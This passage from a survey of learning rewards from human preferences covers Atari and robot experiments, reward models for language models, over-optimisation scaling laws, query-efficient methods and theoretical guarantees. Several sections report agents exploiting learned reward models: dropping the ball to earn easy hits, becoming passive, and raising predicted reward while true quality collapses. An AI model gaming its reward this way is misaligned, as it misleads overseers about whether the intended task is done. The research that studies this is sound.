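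Comparisons can teach an agent only about behaviour it produces, and in some games random play never reaches anything worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore started the agent off with recordings of an expert (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They also generated extra comparisons automatically by assuming any clip of the expert is better than any clip from the agent's early attempts. The agent then trained for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 comparisons.

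The table shows average scores with a synthetic teacher. The 2017 agents had 5,500 comparisons, and the 2018 agents had 6,800. The last column gives the scores of the same demonstration-based algorithm when it learned from the game's true reward.

| Game | 2017, comparisons only | 2018, comparisons only | 2018, with demonstrations | True reward, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
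| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The first two columns differ mainly in the reinforcement learning algorithm, and neither algorithm is consistently better. A poor score may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the reward model. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games.

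Seaquest shows what is lost when a teacher never errs and so reveals only which clip is better. The player controls a submarine and scores by shooting enemies and by rescuing divers, and the reward model had trouble learning how much more a rescue is worth than a hit. The agent never learned to surface. (The removal of episode endings was also to blame, because the agent gained more from extra shooting time than it lost through the penalty for running out of air.)

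In this study, people did better than the program only on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to be helpful caused problems more often. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

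### When the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing clips with single steps made the robots perform much worse. Replacing comparisons with the true total reward of each clip did too, because the rewards varied too much in size for the network to predict them well. Choosing queries by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped the ensemble because it slowed training without improving on random queries.

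In one test, all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, when the agent played at random. These early clips contained little evidence about the situations a better player reaches, so the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

A reward model can fail in this way even after it is fully trained. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not significantly help learning in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

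These reward models had already guided one agent to a good score, but they had learned from that agent's behaviour, and a new agent could reach situations that nobody had judged. While comparisons continue, the new behaviour soon appears in the clips and people can mark it down. The team saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although even with fresh comparisons the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose. The exploited models also tended to predict the timing of rewards less accurately than their total over a long stretch, and an agent can exploit timing errors.

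### A return made of single steps

In both studies, the return of a clip must be a sum of rewards for single steps. The agent therefore gets a reward at every step, instead of a single score at the end from which it would have to work out which actions helped. Because these rewards have the same form as ordinary ones, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use them, including the two quite different ones in the table.

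The reward model can't represent returns such as one for scanning a brick before stacking it, unless the observation records whether the scan has happened. Neither study could have revealed this problem. The synthetic teachers compared clips by adding up the rewards inside them, exactly as the reward model does. The contractors for the Atari games were similarly told, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in." The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a sum of rewards from people who have been asked to judge by one, but not whether people would judge that way without such instructions.

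Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the memory issue in a footnote. Their basic method assumes that the reward depends on the current observation and action. For Atari, they made it depend on the last four observations, which cover about a quarter of a second. The reward network can tell from these which way a ball is moving, but not whether the player picked up a key a minute ago. For partially observable environments, they propose the recurrent network already mentioned.

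The team did not try a recurrent network, and researchers did not go back to return models with memory until 2022. A recurrent network could still have produced a reward at every step, so the agent would have kept its frequent feedback. But the network alone would not have been enough, because people who see 1.7 seconds of play and ignore everything before it provide no evidence about how events a minute apart should combine.

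### One score for a complete response

Researchers adapted the method to language models by dropping the sum of per-step rewards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and its trajectory is the complete response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the reward model takes the prompt x and a finished response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) states that the reward model gives no reward at intermediate steps and that there is no discounting. Although the literature calls it a reward model, it is in effect a return model, because it scores the whole trajectory.

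A reward model that scores a language model's whole response can judge properties of the full text, such as whether the ending contradicts the beginning. History is also not a problem, because the state already contains every earlier token. However, the language model receives only one score per response. This is less of a handicap than it would be for a robot, because a pretrained language model already writes fluently and doesn't have to find a good response by random trial.

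Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. For tasks about style, people preferred a model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the original 86% of the time. The summarisation models were tuned on 60,000 choices and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Here, too, the timing of the choices mattered. On one of the two summarisation data sets, people preferred the model that received new judgements during training 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's output.

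To stop the policy π from drifting too far from the original model ρ, they trained it on a modified score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Training penalizes the policy for responses that it produces much more often than the original model did. The log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the original model's, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

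Stiennon and colleagues then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all kinds of instructions, using 40 contractors and prompts submitted mostly by customers. People preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

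### When the score rises and quality falls

Language models also let researchers measure the failure seen in Hero and Pong, which they call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved, then got worse while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

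Collecting enough human judgements to trace such curves is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose verdicts counted as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its answers. They optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score followed

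best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The true score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and falls after that. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so that the decline was gentler.

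Two mechanisms explain why the true score rises more slowly than the learned score and then falls. If the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, picking the response with the highest learned score partly selects for high noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of the predicted improvement is real. This makes progress slower than it looks, but can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers have become far too long.

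Errors have this effect when they favour something the policy can produce more of. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the responses perfectly.

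The obvious precautions against overoptimisation help only partly. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the original model but didn't raise the true score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons.

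Continuing to collect comparisons had worked in Atari. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd ln k to the final score if α and β stay the same. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models and a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most of the gains levelled off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Diminishing gains would be expected from the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula.

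Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. The 2017 Atari system, by contrast, kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight. Wolf and colleagues also found it safer to restart the policy from the original model in each round, because a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

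How much improvement a given number of comparisons can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln n). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy that has learned nothing about any others can do no better than choose the best of these. A limit on the KL divergence, K, restricts the gain in a similar way, which leads to the bound

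gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Any less wastes information, and any more invites over-optimisation.

If the gain follows √(ln M), it grows very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The team tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score and ln M explained 99.0%, while √M and M fitted far worse. The returns clearly diminish steeply, though the exact form is uncertain.

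The theory fits surprisingly well, given that it assumes a judgement about one response reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas the purpose of a reward network is to generalise between them. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy by reinforcement learning, and no people took part.

Studies of this kind look for the point at which a single measure of true quality starts to fall. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots for which this test would detect the problem too late. As their policies trained on a learned visual reward, their success rate rose, but so did the frequency of one particular kind of failure. Anyone watching only the success rate would have concluded that the reward was working, but the researchers could see both trends because they read them directly from the simulator's state.

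## Getting by with fewer human comparisons, from 2019

Each answer to a query is a choice between two clips, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and the judge never errs. A judge who picks the wrong clip 10% of the time can convey at most 0.53 bits per answer. If the reward model already predicts the answer with 95% confidence, even an infallible judge adds only 0.29 bits on average. The 700 answers used to train each simulated robot in 2017 therefore held at most 88 bytes, about as much as a short sentence, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning receives a numerical reward at every step, for millions of steps.

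An hour of a contractor's time is cheap, but a doctor's costs far more, and someone who wants a robot to do things their own way has to spend that hour themselves for each new behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each answer, ask better questions, or get answers from somewhere else. Most tested their ideas with synthetic teachers. These tests can measure how many answers an algorithm needs, but not whether people would answer as the synthetic teachers do.

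### Ranked demonstrations and recycled experience

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that needs no human queries during training. It starts with a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A ranking of 12 demonstrations gives a preference for all 66 pairs, although it contains at most 29 bits of information. T-REX cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from these demonstrations and always labels the clip from the better demonstration as the better clip. Some of these labels are wrong, because a worse demonstration can include stretches of good play, but with enough clips the errors largely average out.

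The reward network then learns what distinguishes better play from worse, and an agent that maximises its reward can outperform the best demonstration. T-REX agents did so in seven of eight Atari games. The rankings came from the games' scores and so had no errors, but in a separate test the method still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. The method's weakness is that nobody judges the new agent's behaviour. The reward model is frozen from the start, like the reward models that agents exploited in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

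Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the queries but made two changes to the training around them. The first concerns the earliest queries, which are often wasted because an untrained robot just twitches and one twitch looks much like another. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of unsupervised pre-training, in which the agent gets a reward for novelty:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest neighbour of state s among the states visited so far. The agent learns to visit many different states, so the first clips show behaviour worth comparing.

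The second change is relabelling. The 2017 system used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from the agent's latest behaviour and then discard it. PEBBLE stores every step in a buffer and recalculates all the rewards there whenever the reward model changes, so one new answer can correct the rewards for all the agent's past steps.

PEBBLE taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip from 50 human comparisons, where the 2017 system had used 900. It taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg from 200. These demonstrations show that people can teach such behaviours quickly, but no score measured how well the robots performed them. The quantitative tests against other algorithms used a synthetic teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

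The same group addressed this weakness in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with synthetic teachers that are imperfect in controlled ways. For clips of H steps, the teacher prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ (rₜᴬ − rₜᴮ)))

A low β makes the teacher inconsistent, and a γ below 1 makes it give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. Other teachers skip a query when both clips are poor, call close pairs equal, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. PEBBLE performed much worse with the teacher that gave wrong answers than with a perfect teacher. Choosing queries by the reward models' disagreement, which had given mixed results in 2017, generally worked better than choosing them at random.

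B-Pref is a harder test than one with a perfect teacher, but its simulated teachers still judge behaviour by adding up rewards, and they make mistakes on random queries. A person who consistently misjudges one type of behaviour is a different problem, because collecting more answers does not average out those errors.

### Comparing behaviour that never happened

A robot must normally carry out two behaviours before anyone can compare them, which takes time and can be dangerous. The alternative is to simulate them with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, used one both to plan and to produce queries. Their robot samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the predicted trajectories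 with the current reward model. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process.

Planning of this kind discards nearly all of its candidates. The new method, MoP-RL, keeps some from every round, because those from the last round alone would be too similar to compare reliably and earlier ones are more varied. It then asks the judge to compare the pairs whose answers should give the most information about the reward.

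In a simple maze, MoP-RL and PEBBLE each received 60 answers. MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 training episodes, and PEBBLE after 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 episodes to learn a model of the maze's dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's pre-training, so it needed about three times as many episodes in total. The extra episodes are worthwhile if one dynamics model serves many users, since the physics doesn't depend on what they want.

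MoP-RL can also use the dynamics model to create comparisons that need no human labels. It trains a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, runs it inside the model with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. In a version of the maze where the agent saw only images, adding these comparisons raised the success rate from 25% to 69%, with 1,000 answers in both cases, while PEBBLE never reached the goal.

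All these answers came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped close pairs, and both methods received the same number. The experiments therefore show that a dynamics model, once it exists, can reduce the number of training episodes, but not that it reduces the number of answers needed. A person would also have to judge pictures of predicted states, and if the prediction is wrong, an honest answer would be about behavior the robot will not produce.

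Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use the model to decide what the robot should actually try. They train several networks for each of three things: the reward, the dynamics and the value of the state at the end of the plan. Where the networks for one of these differ, the agent is uncertain. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions that maximises

Σₜ γᵗ (r + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ (q + λ_qσ_q)

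where r and q are the average predictions of reward and final value, each σ is an uncertainty, and each λ is a weight that the system adjusts as it learns. The robot is thus drawn both to behaviour that looks good and to behaviour it knows little about. Queries likewise favour clips with high and uncertain predicted rewards. Once the budget of answers is used up, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

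Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer. Its success rate, averaged over all of training so that early success counts, was 76%, compared with 63% for the same system without the uncertainty terms and optimistic queries, and about 61% for two methods with no dynamics model. The average fell to 69% with ordinary query selection and to 70% when the system ignored uncertainty about the dynamics. Ignoring uncertainty about the reward made almost no difference (75.5%), even though the answers are meant for learning the reward. Here too, the answers came from the simulator's true reward.

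### Asking about the best policy

A reward model is used to find a good policy, and much of its accuracy may be unnecessary for that. Suppose two actions end the episode immediately, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1, while two others have a known reward of zero but lead to a high return later. A method that selects queries by reward uncertainty would query the first two actions, even though the agent should take neither.

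In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. Hospitals, for example, have such records but can't experiment on patients to get better ones. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) first learn a dynamics model from the record. They then train several reward models on the comparisons collected so far and find the best policy under each. They run these policies in the dynamics model and ask for a comparison of the two trajectories for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most. Every query therefore concerns behaviour that might be the best available.

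This method, Sim-OPRL, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, because a plan that relies on unrecorded events can't be checked. UBP2 gives a bonus for the same uncertainty, since its robot can go and find out what happens.

The table shows how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 0 to 100 scale. The first column is for a method that picks the most uncertain pair of recorded trajectories, and the last is for one that is allowed to run its policies in the real environment.

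| Environment | Recorded pairs | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a toy problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid, four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed about a quarter fewer answers in three of the environments and nearly two thirds fewer in the sepsis simulation. The answers appear to have come from a program, so the table measures how informative the queries are for a judge who fits the assumed model. Doctors might find invented patient histories harder to compare than real ones, although Pace and colleagues point out that using invented histories would avoid showing doctors confidential records.

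Poor records also increase the number of answers needed, which grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable loss and ε_T is the part of it caused by errors in the dynamics model. If the acceptable loss is 20 points and model errors account for 10, four times as many answers are needed as with a perfect model.

### Ten queries

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, also learn offline but ask only about recorded behaviour. Their method trains two reward networks on different random samples of the answers, then uses each to train a value function V, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given point if it acts well. The next query is the pair of trajectories that maximises

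| (V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂)) |

Suppose V₁ gives the first trajectory 8 and the second 3, while V₂ gives them 2 and 6. The criterion is (8 − 2) − (3 − 6) = 9. V₁ ranks the first trajectory higher and V₂ the second, so either answer will contradict one of them. If V₂ instead gave 2 and −3, it would be 6 lower than V₁ on both trajectories, and the criterion would be zero, as it should be for a constant offset. Using values also deals with the irrelevant actions in the example above, since the value of acting well doesn't depend on the rewards of actions that a good agent would avoid.

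The criterion can still waste a query. If V₁ puts the first trajectory ahead by 12 and V₂ puts it ahead by 1, the criterion equals 11, even though both functions predict the same winner.

OPRIDE's second component is meant to prevent over-optimisation, which is a particular danger when the reward is learned from so few answers. Offline learning computes the value of a step as its reward plus γ times the value of what follows. OPRIDE normally sets γ to 0.99, but lowers it to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each training batch on which the value estimates differ most. Future value is therefore reduced by about 30% if it lies beyond one such step, and by about half if it lies beyond two. This makes the agent cautious only if values are positive. Yang and colleagues guarantee this by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, since comparisons of equally long clips would not determine whether values are positive.

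With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 points on ten Meta-World tasks. The next best method, which also chooses queries for their information about the best policy but does so more laboriously, scored 57, and three others scored between 25 and 31. On some tasks, the choice of queries mattered a lot. When the arm had to sweep an object along, OPRIDE scored 79, but only 18 when it chose queries by disagreement about rewards and 29 when it chose them at random. In a simple reaching task, all three versions scored between 83 and 88.

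Ten bits are too few to describe how to use a robot arm, but the agent only needs the answers to find the good part of the recorded data. Each data set contained 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 came from a competent hand-written program with some noise added. In the other 950, random actions replaced most of the program's actions. Offline algorithms also stay close to recorded behaviour anyway. In one pushing task, an agent trained with every reward set to zero scored 57.5, and OPRIDE scored 59.1. In the sweeping task, the zero-reward agent scored only 29, so the answers contributed a lot there. More queries helped in some tasks. The score for hammering a nail rose from 50 with ten queries to 76 with 20, and levelled off at about 80.

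A scripted teacher seems to have answered these queries, since Yang and colleagues present a separate Atari experiment as their test with real people. There, 15 people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games, with 257 in Breakout against 154 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that the method tolerates human answers and learns from images. But the experiment used 750 comparisons per game, so it didn't test whether ten answers from a person would be enough.

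The mathematical analysis of OPRIDE uses a return model, while the implementation uses a reward model. Yang and colleagues say they made the switch to simplify the theory. With a return model, the proof can keep a set of all return functions that fit the answers well enough, and narrow it as answers arrive, without working out how any return divides into steps. In the implementation, the reward networks have to label every step in the record because the offline algorithm learns values from individual rewards. The proof gives a regret bound, which limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. This bound applies to an idealised algorithm that searches all plausible return functions and policies. The version that produced the scores approximates this search with two networks.

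### Vision-language models as judges

A machine can also make comparisons in place of people. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, can score how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) score each frame of a clip this way, add up the scores and prefer the clip with the higher total. Alone, these judgements were too noisy to teach the robot anything useful.

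Their system, PrefVLM, therefore checks each machine answer against the reward model's own prediction. It keeps the answer if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they strongly disagree. It sends a sample of the cases in between to a person, and uses the person's answers to adjust the vision-language model as well. An extra training task, predicting which action the robot took between two frames, helps the model adapt as the robot's behaviour changes. Without this task, success rates rose at first and then fell.

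On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 answers matched PEBBLE with 2,000. It needed only 500 when its vision-language model had already been adjusted on a related task. Ghosh and colleagues call the answers "human feedback", but they may have come from a program. PEBBLE's questions are about its current behaviour, so each run needs new answers, and five runs on each of five tasks would have required 50,000 human judgements for PEBBLE alone. If a program did stand in for people, the results show that the vision-language model can replace half of a reliable teacher's answers. A less reliable teacher would also pass its errors on to the model.

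Some methods, including *RL-VLM-F* (2024) and *VLM-AR3L* (2026), have the machine judge compare two single images instead of two clips. One image is often enough for tasks such as opening a drawer, where success is visible in the final scene. The judge's answer also applies to a single state, so the system doesn't have to work out which steps of a clip led to the preference. But a single image can't show how the robot got there. A robot that moved straight to the drawer may end up looking identical to one that first waved its arm about.

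*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single image and draws the path of the robot's hand on it as a line that darkens with time. GPT-4o first describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks one or declares no preference. Drawing the path made GPT-4o's choices about 15–20% more accurate. The full method succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts on Meta-World tasks, compared with less than 50% for standard approaches.

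Part of this gain may come from a second change. VARP trains the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to predict a high return for the agent's current behaviour, to keep the reward in line with what the agent can achieve. As written, though, the extra term raises the reward for whatever the agent does, good or bad. Adding the same constant to every reward would also raise the predicted return without changing any predicted preference, so the term needs some limit on the size of the rewards.

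VARP's training used no human judgments of behaviour, and the simulator's reward was the standard for accuracy. The results therefore show that a general-purpose model can detect whether a robot is making progress on a familiar task, but not that it can predict what a particular user would like.

### Answers from other tasks

People often want the same things from a robot in different tasks, such as direct movements and a steady grip. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these shared preferences to train a robot for a new task without collecting human comparisons for it. The comparisons come from earlier tasks, usually two or three. Students and staff who knew something about robot arms made 100 comparisons for each.

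PrefO2O converts each clip into a short list of numbers and describes a pair of clips by the difference between their lists. Training makes these differences similar across tasks while keeping them predictive of which clip the person preferred. When the robot starts on the new task, the system pairs up its clips and matches each pair to earlier pairs that occupy a similar place in the overall pattern. It then labels the new pair by a vote among the earlier answers, and gives the label less weight if the vote was split or the matches were poor. In one case, the vote on a pair of sweeping clips drew mainly on a pair of door-opening clips, because in both pairs the robot grasped the object in only one clip.

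The scoring network in PrefO2O is a return model because it takes a whole clip as input. To get a reward for each step, the system rescores the most recent stretch of behaviour after every action. The network averages the features of all the steps and then processes the average, so it could in principle reward a clip containing both a scan and a stack without rewarding either alone. But averaging discards the order of events, as it did in PPL.

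In simulation, robots trained in this way did at least as well as robots that PEBBLE trained on the new task itself. Success rates fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier answers were about a different robot. Wang and colleagues then transferred two policies to a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and put an object into a container in six of ten. The best earlier transfer method succeeded twice at stacking and once at the container task.

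People gave the original answers about the old tasks, which makes this stronger evidence about human teaching than most of the work above. However, the PEBBLE baseline learned from a scripted teacher, and the researchers measured success by whether the robot completed the task. The experiments therefore show that human answers about old tasks can help a robot complete a new one. If a user wanted something unusual in the new task, such as a slow approach near a glass, the system could learn this only by querying the user.

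### Drone acrobatics

An acrobatic flight manoeuvre should look good as well as be completed. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation to perform figures such as a powerloop, a fast vertical loop, and then flew them on real drones. Their reward model predicts a range for each step's reward instead of a single number. It uses this range when predicting preferences, so its predictions are less confident for clips whose rewards are more uncertain.

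Measured with a hand-designed reward, the new method scored 88% as high as an agent trained directly on that reward, while the standard preference-based method scored 55%. These figures show that the new reward model learns more from the comparisons. They don't measure style, which people judged. Those judgements shaped the look of several manoeuvres that the real drones later flew.

The team also found that the hand-designed reward agreed with people about which of two flights was better in only 60.7% of cases, when agreement by chance would be 50%. A synthetic teacher based on that reward would have contradicted people in about two of every five comparisons. If an algorithm learns quickly from a synthetic teacher on tasks like this one, that is weak evidence that it would learn what people want.

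## What has been proved about learning from trajectory comparisons, from 2020

A mathematical guarantee covers every task that satisfies its assumptions, whereas an experiment with a synthetic teacher measures how many answers one algorithm needs on one task. Theorists usually prove that if the judge answers according to a stated model, N comparisons are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. They count the episodes an agent runs (sample complexity) separately from the judgements it asks for (query complexity). Other guarantees limit cumulative regret, the total return the agent loses over T rounds of learning because it isn't yet following the best policy. If cumulative regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

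### The preference model behind the proofs

Much of the theory uses a generalised linear preference model:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(⟨φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), w⟩)

Here φ turns a trajectory τ into d numbers, called features, by a rule given to the agent in advance. The weights w are unknown. The link function σ is a rising curve that converts a difference in score into a probability. If σ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The features could be PPL's fractions of sensor readings or any other numerical description of the trajectory. For example, one feature could equal 1 if the robot scanned the brick before stacking it and 0 otherwise, which gives a history-dependent return, but someone has to think of that feature first.

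The proofs also require the curve to have some slope. Let κ be 1 divided by the smallest slope at any score difference that can occur. For the logistic curve, κ is 4 if all scores are nearly equal, about 150 if they differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. Where the curve is almost flat, the judge picks the same trajectory nearly every time, so the answers give little information about how much better it is. Measuring a score difference close to zero with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers, while measuring a difference of 10 with the same precision takes about 2.2 million. Because rewards add up over an episode, κ can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

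### Dueling RL

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent runs two trajectories per round and learns which one the judge prefers. The paper proves that the average loss, or regret, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but it doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of rounds. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, kept the set-up, bounded the regret after any finite number of rounds, and allowed the score to depend on the whole trajectory.

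Their first algorithm assumes that the agent knows the environment's dynamics, so it can calculate the average features φ(π) of any policy π without running it. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights w to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Keep every policy that could still be the best. A policy drops out if another one's estimated score is higher by more than the uncertainty in the difference.
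3. From the policies that remain, pick the two whose difference in average features is the most uncertain.
4. Run each of them once and ask the judge which trajectory is better.

The uncertainty about a difference x = φ(π₁) − φ(π₂) is proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where the matrix V is the sum of xxᵀ over all pairs compared so far. Suppose there are two features, and 100 earlier pairs differed by one unit in only the first, while one pair differed by one unit in only the second. V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal (ignoring a small starting term), so the square root is 0.1 for a one-unit difference in the first feature and 1 for the same difference in the second. The agent will next compare policies that differ in the second feature, as long as both could still be the best.

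That condition keeps the regret low. A policy that could still be the best can be much worse than the best one only if the uncertainty is large. The comparison then reduces the uncertainty, which can't happen very often with d features. The regret grows as d√T, apart from logarithms and constants that depend on κ and on the sizes of the features and weights. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Lower bounds for simpler problems also grow as d√T, so the dependence on d and T can't be improved much.

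If the agent doesn't know the dynamics, it estimates them from its own runs and makes extra allowance for policies that rely on actions it has rarely tried. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the bound becomes, up to logarithms,

κd√T + H^{3/2}√(SAdTH) + HS√(AdTH)

The first term comes from having to learn what the judge wants, and the other two come from having to learn how the environment works.

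Ordinary reinforcement learning can explore by adding a bonus to any action whose value is uncertain. A comparison only gives information about the difference between two trajectories, so the agent has to choose which pair to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main challenge as finding the pairs whose uncertainty matters most for improving the policy.

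Dueling RL solves this problem in theory by searching over all history-dependent policies. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, such policies that involve no randomness. The proof shows that the policies that matter are similar enough for the statistical guarantee to hold despite their number, but a computer would still have to search them.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

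Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if preferences come from an underlying reward, an existing reward-based algorithm can learn from comparisons through an interface that converts them into rewards. The interface first runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀, and keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. The algorithm then asks it to score each new trajectory τ. If the functions in the set give roughly the same value for how much better τ is than τ₀, the interface returns that value without querying the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface uses the link function to convert τ's share of wins into a score and removes the reward functions that don't fit.

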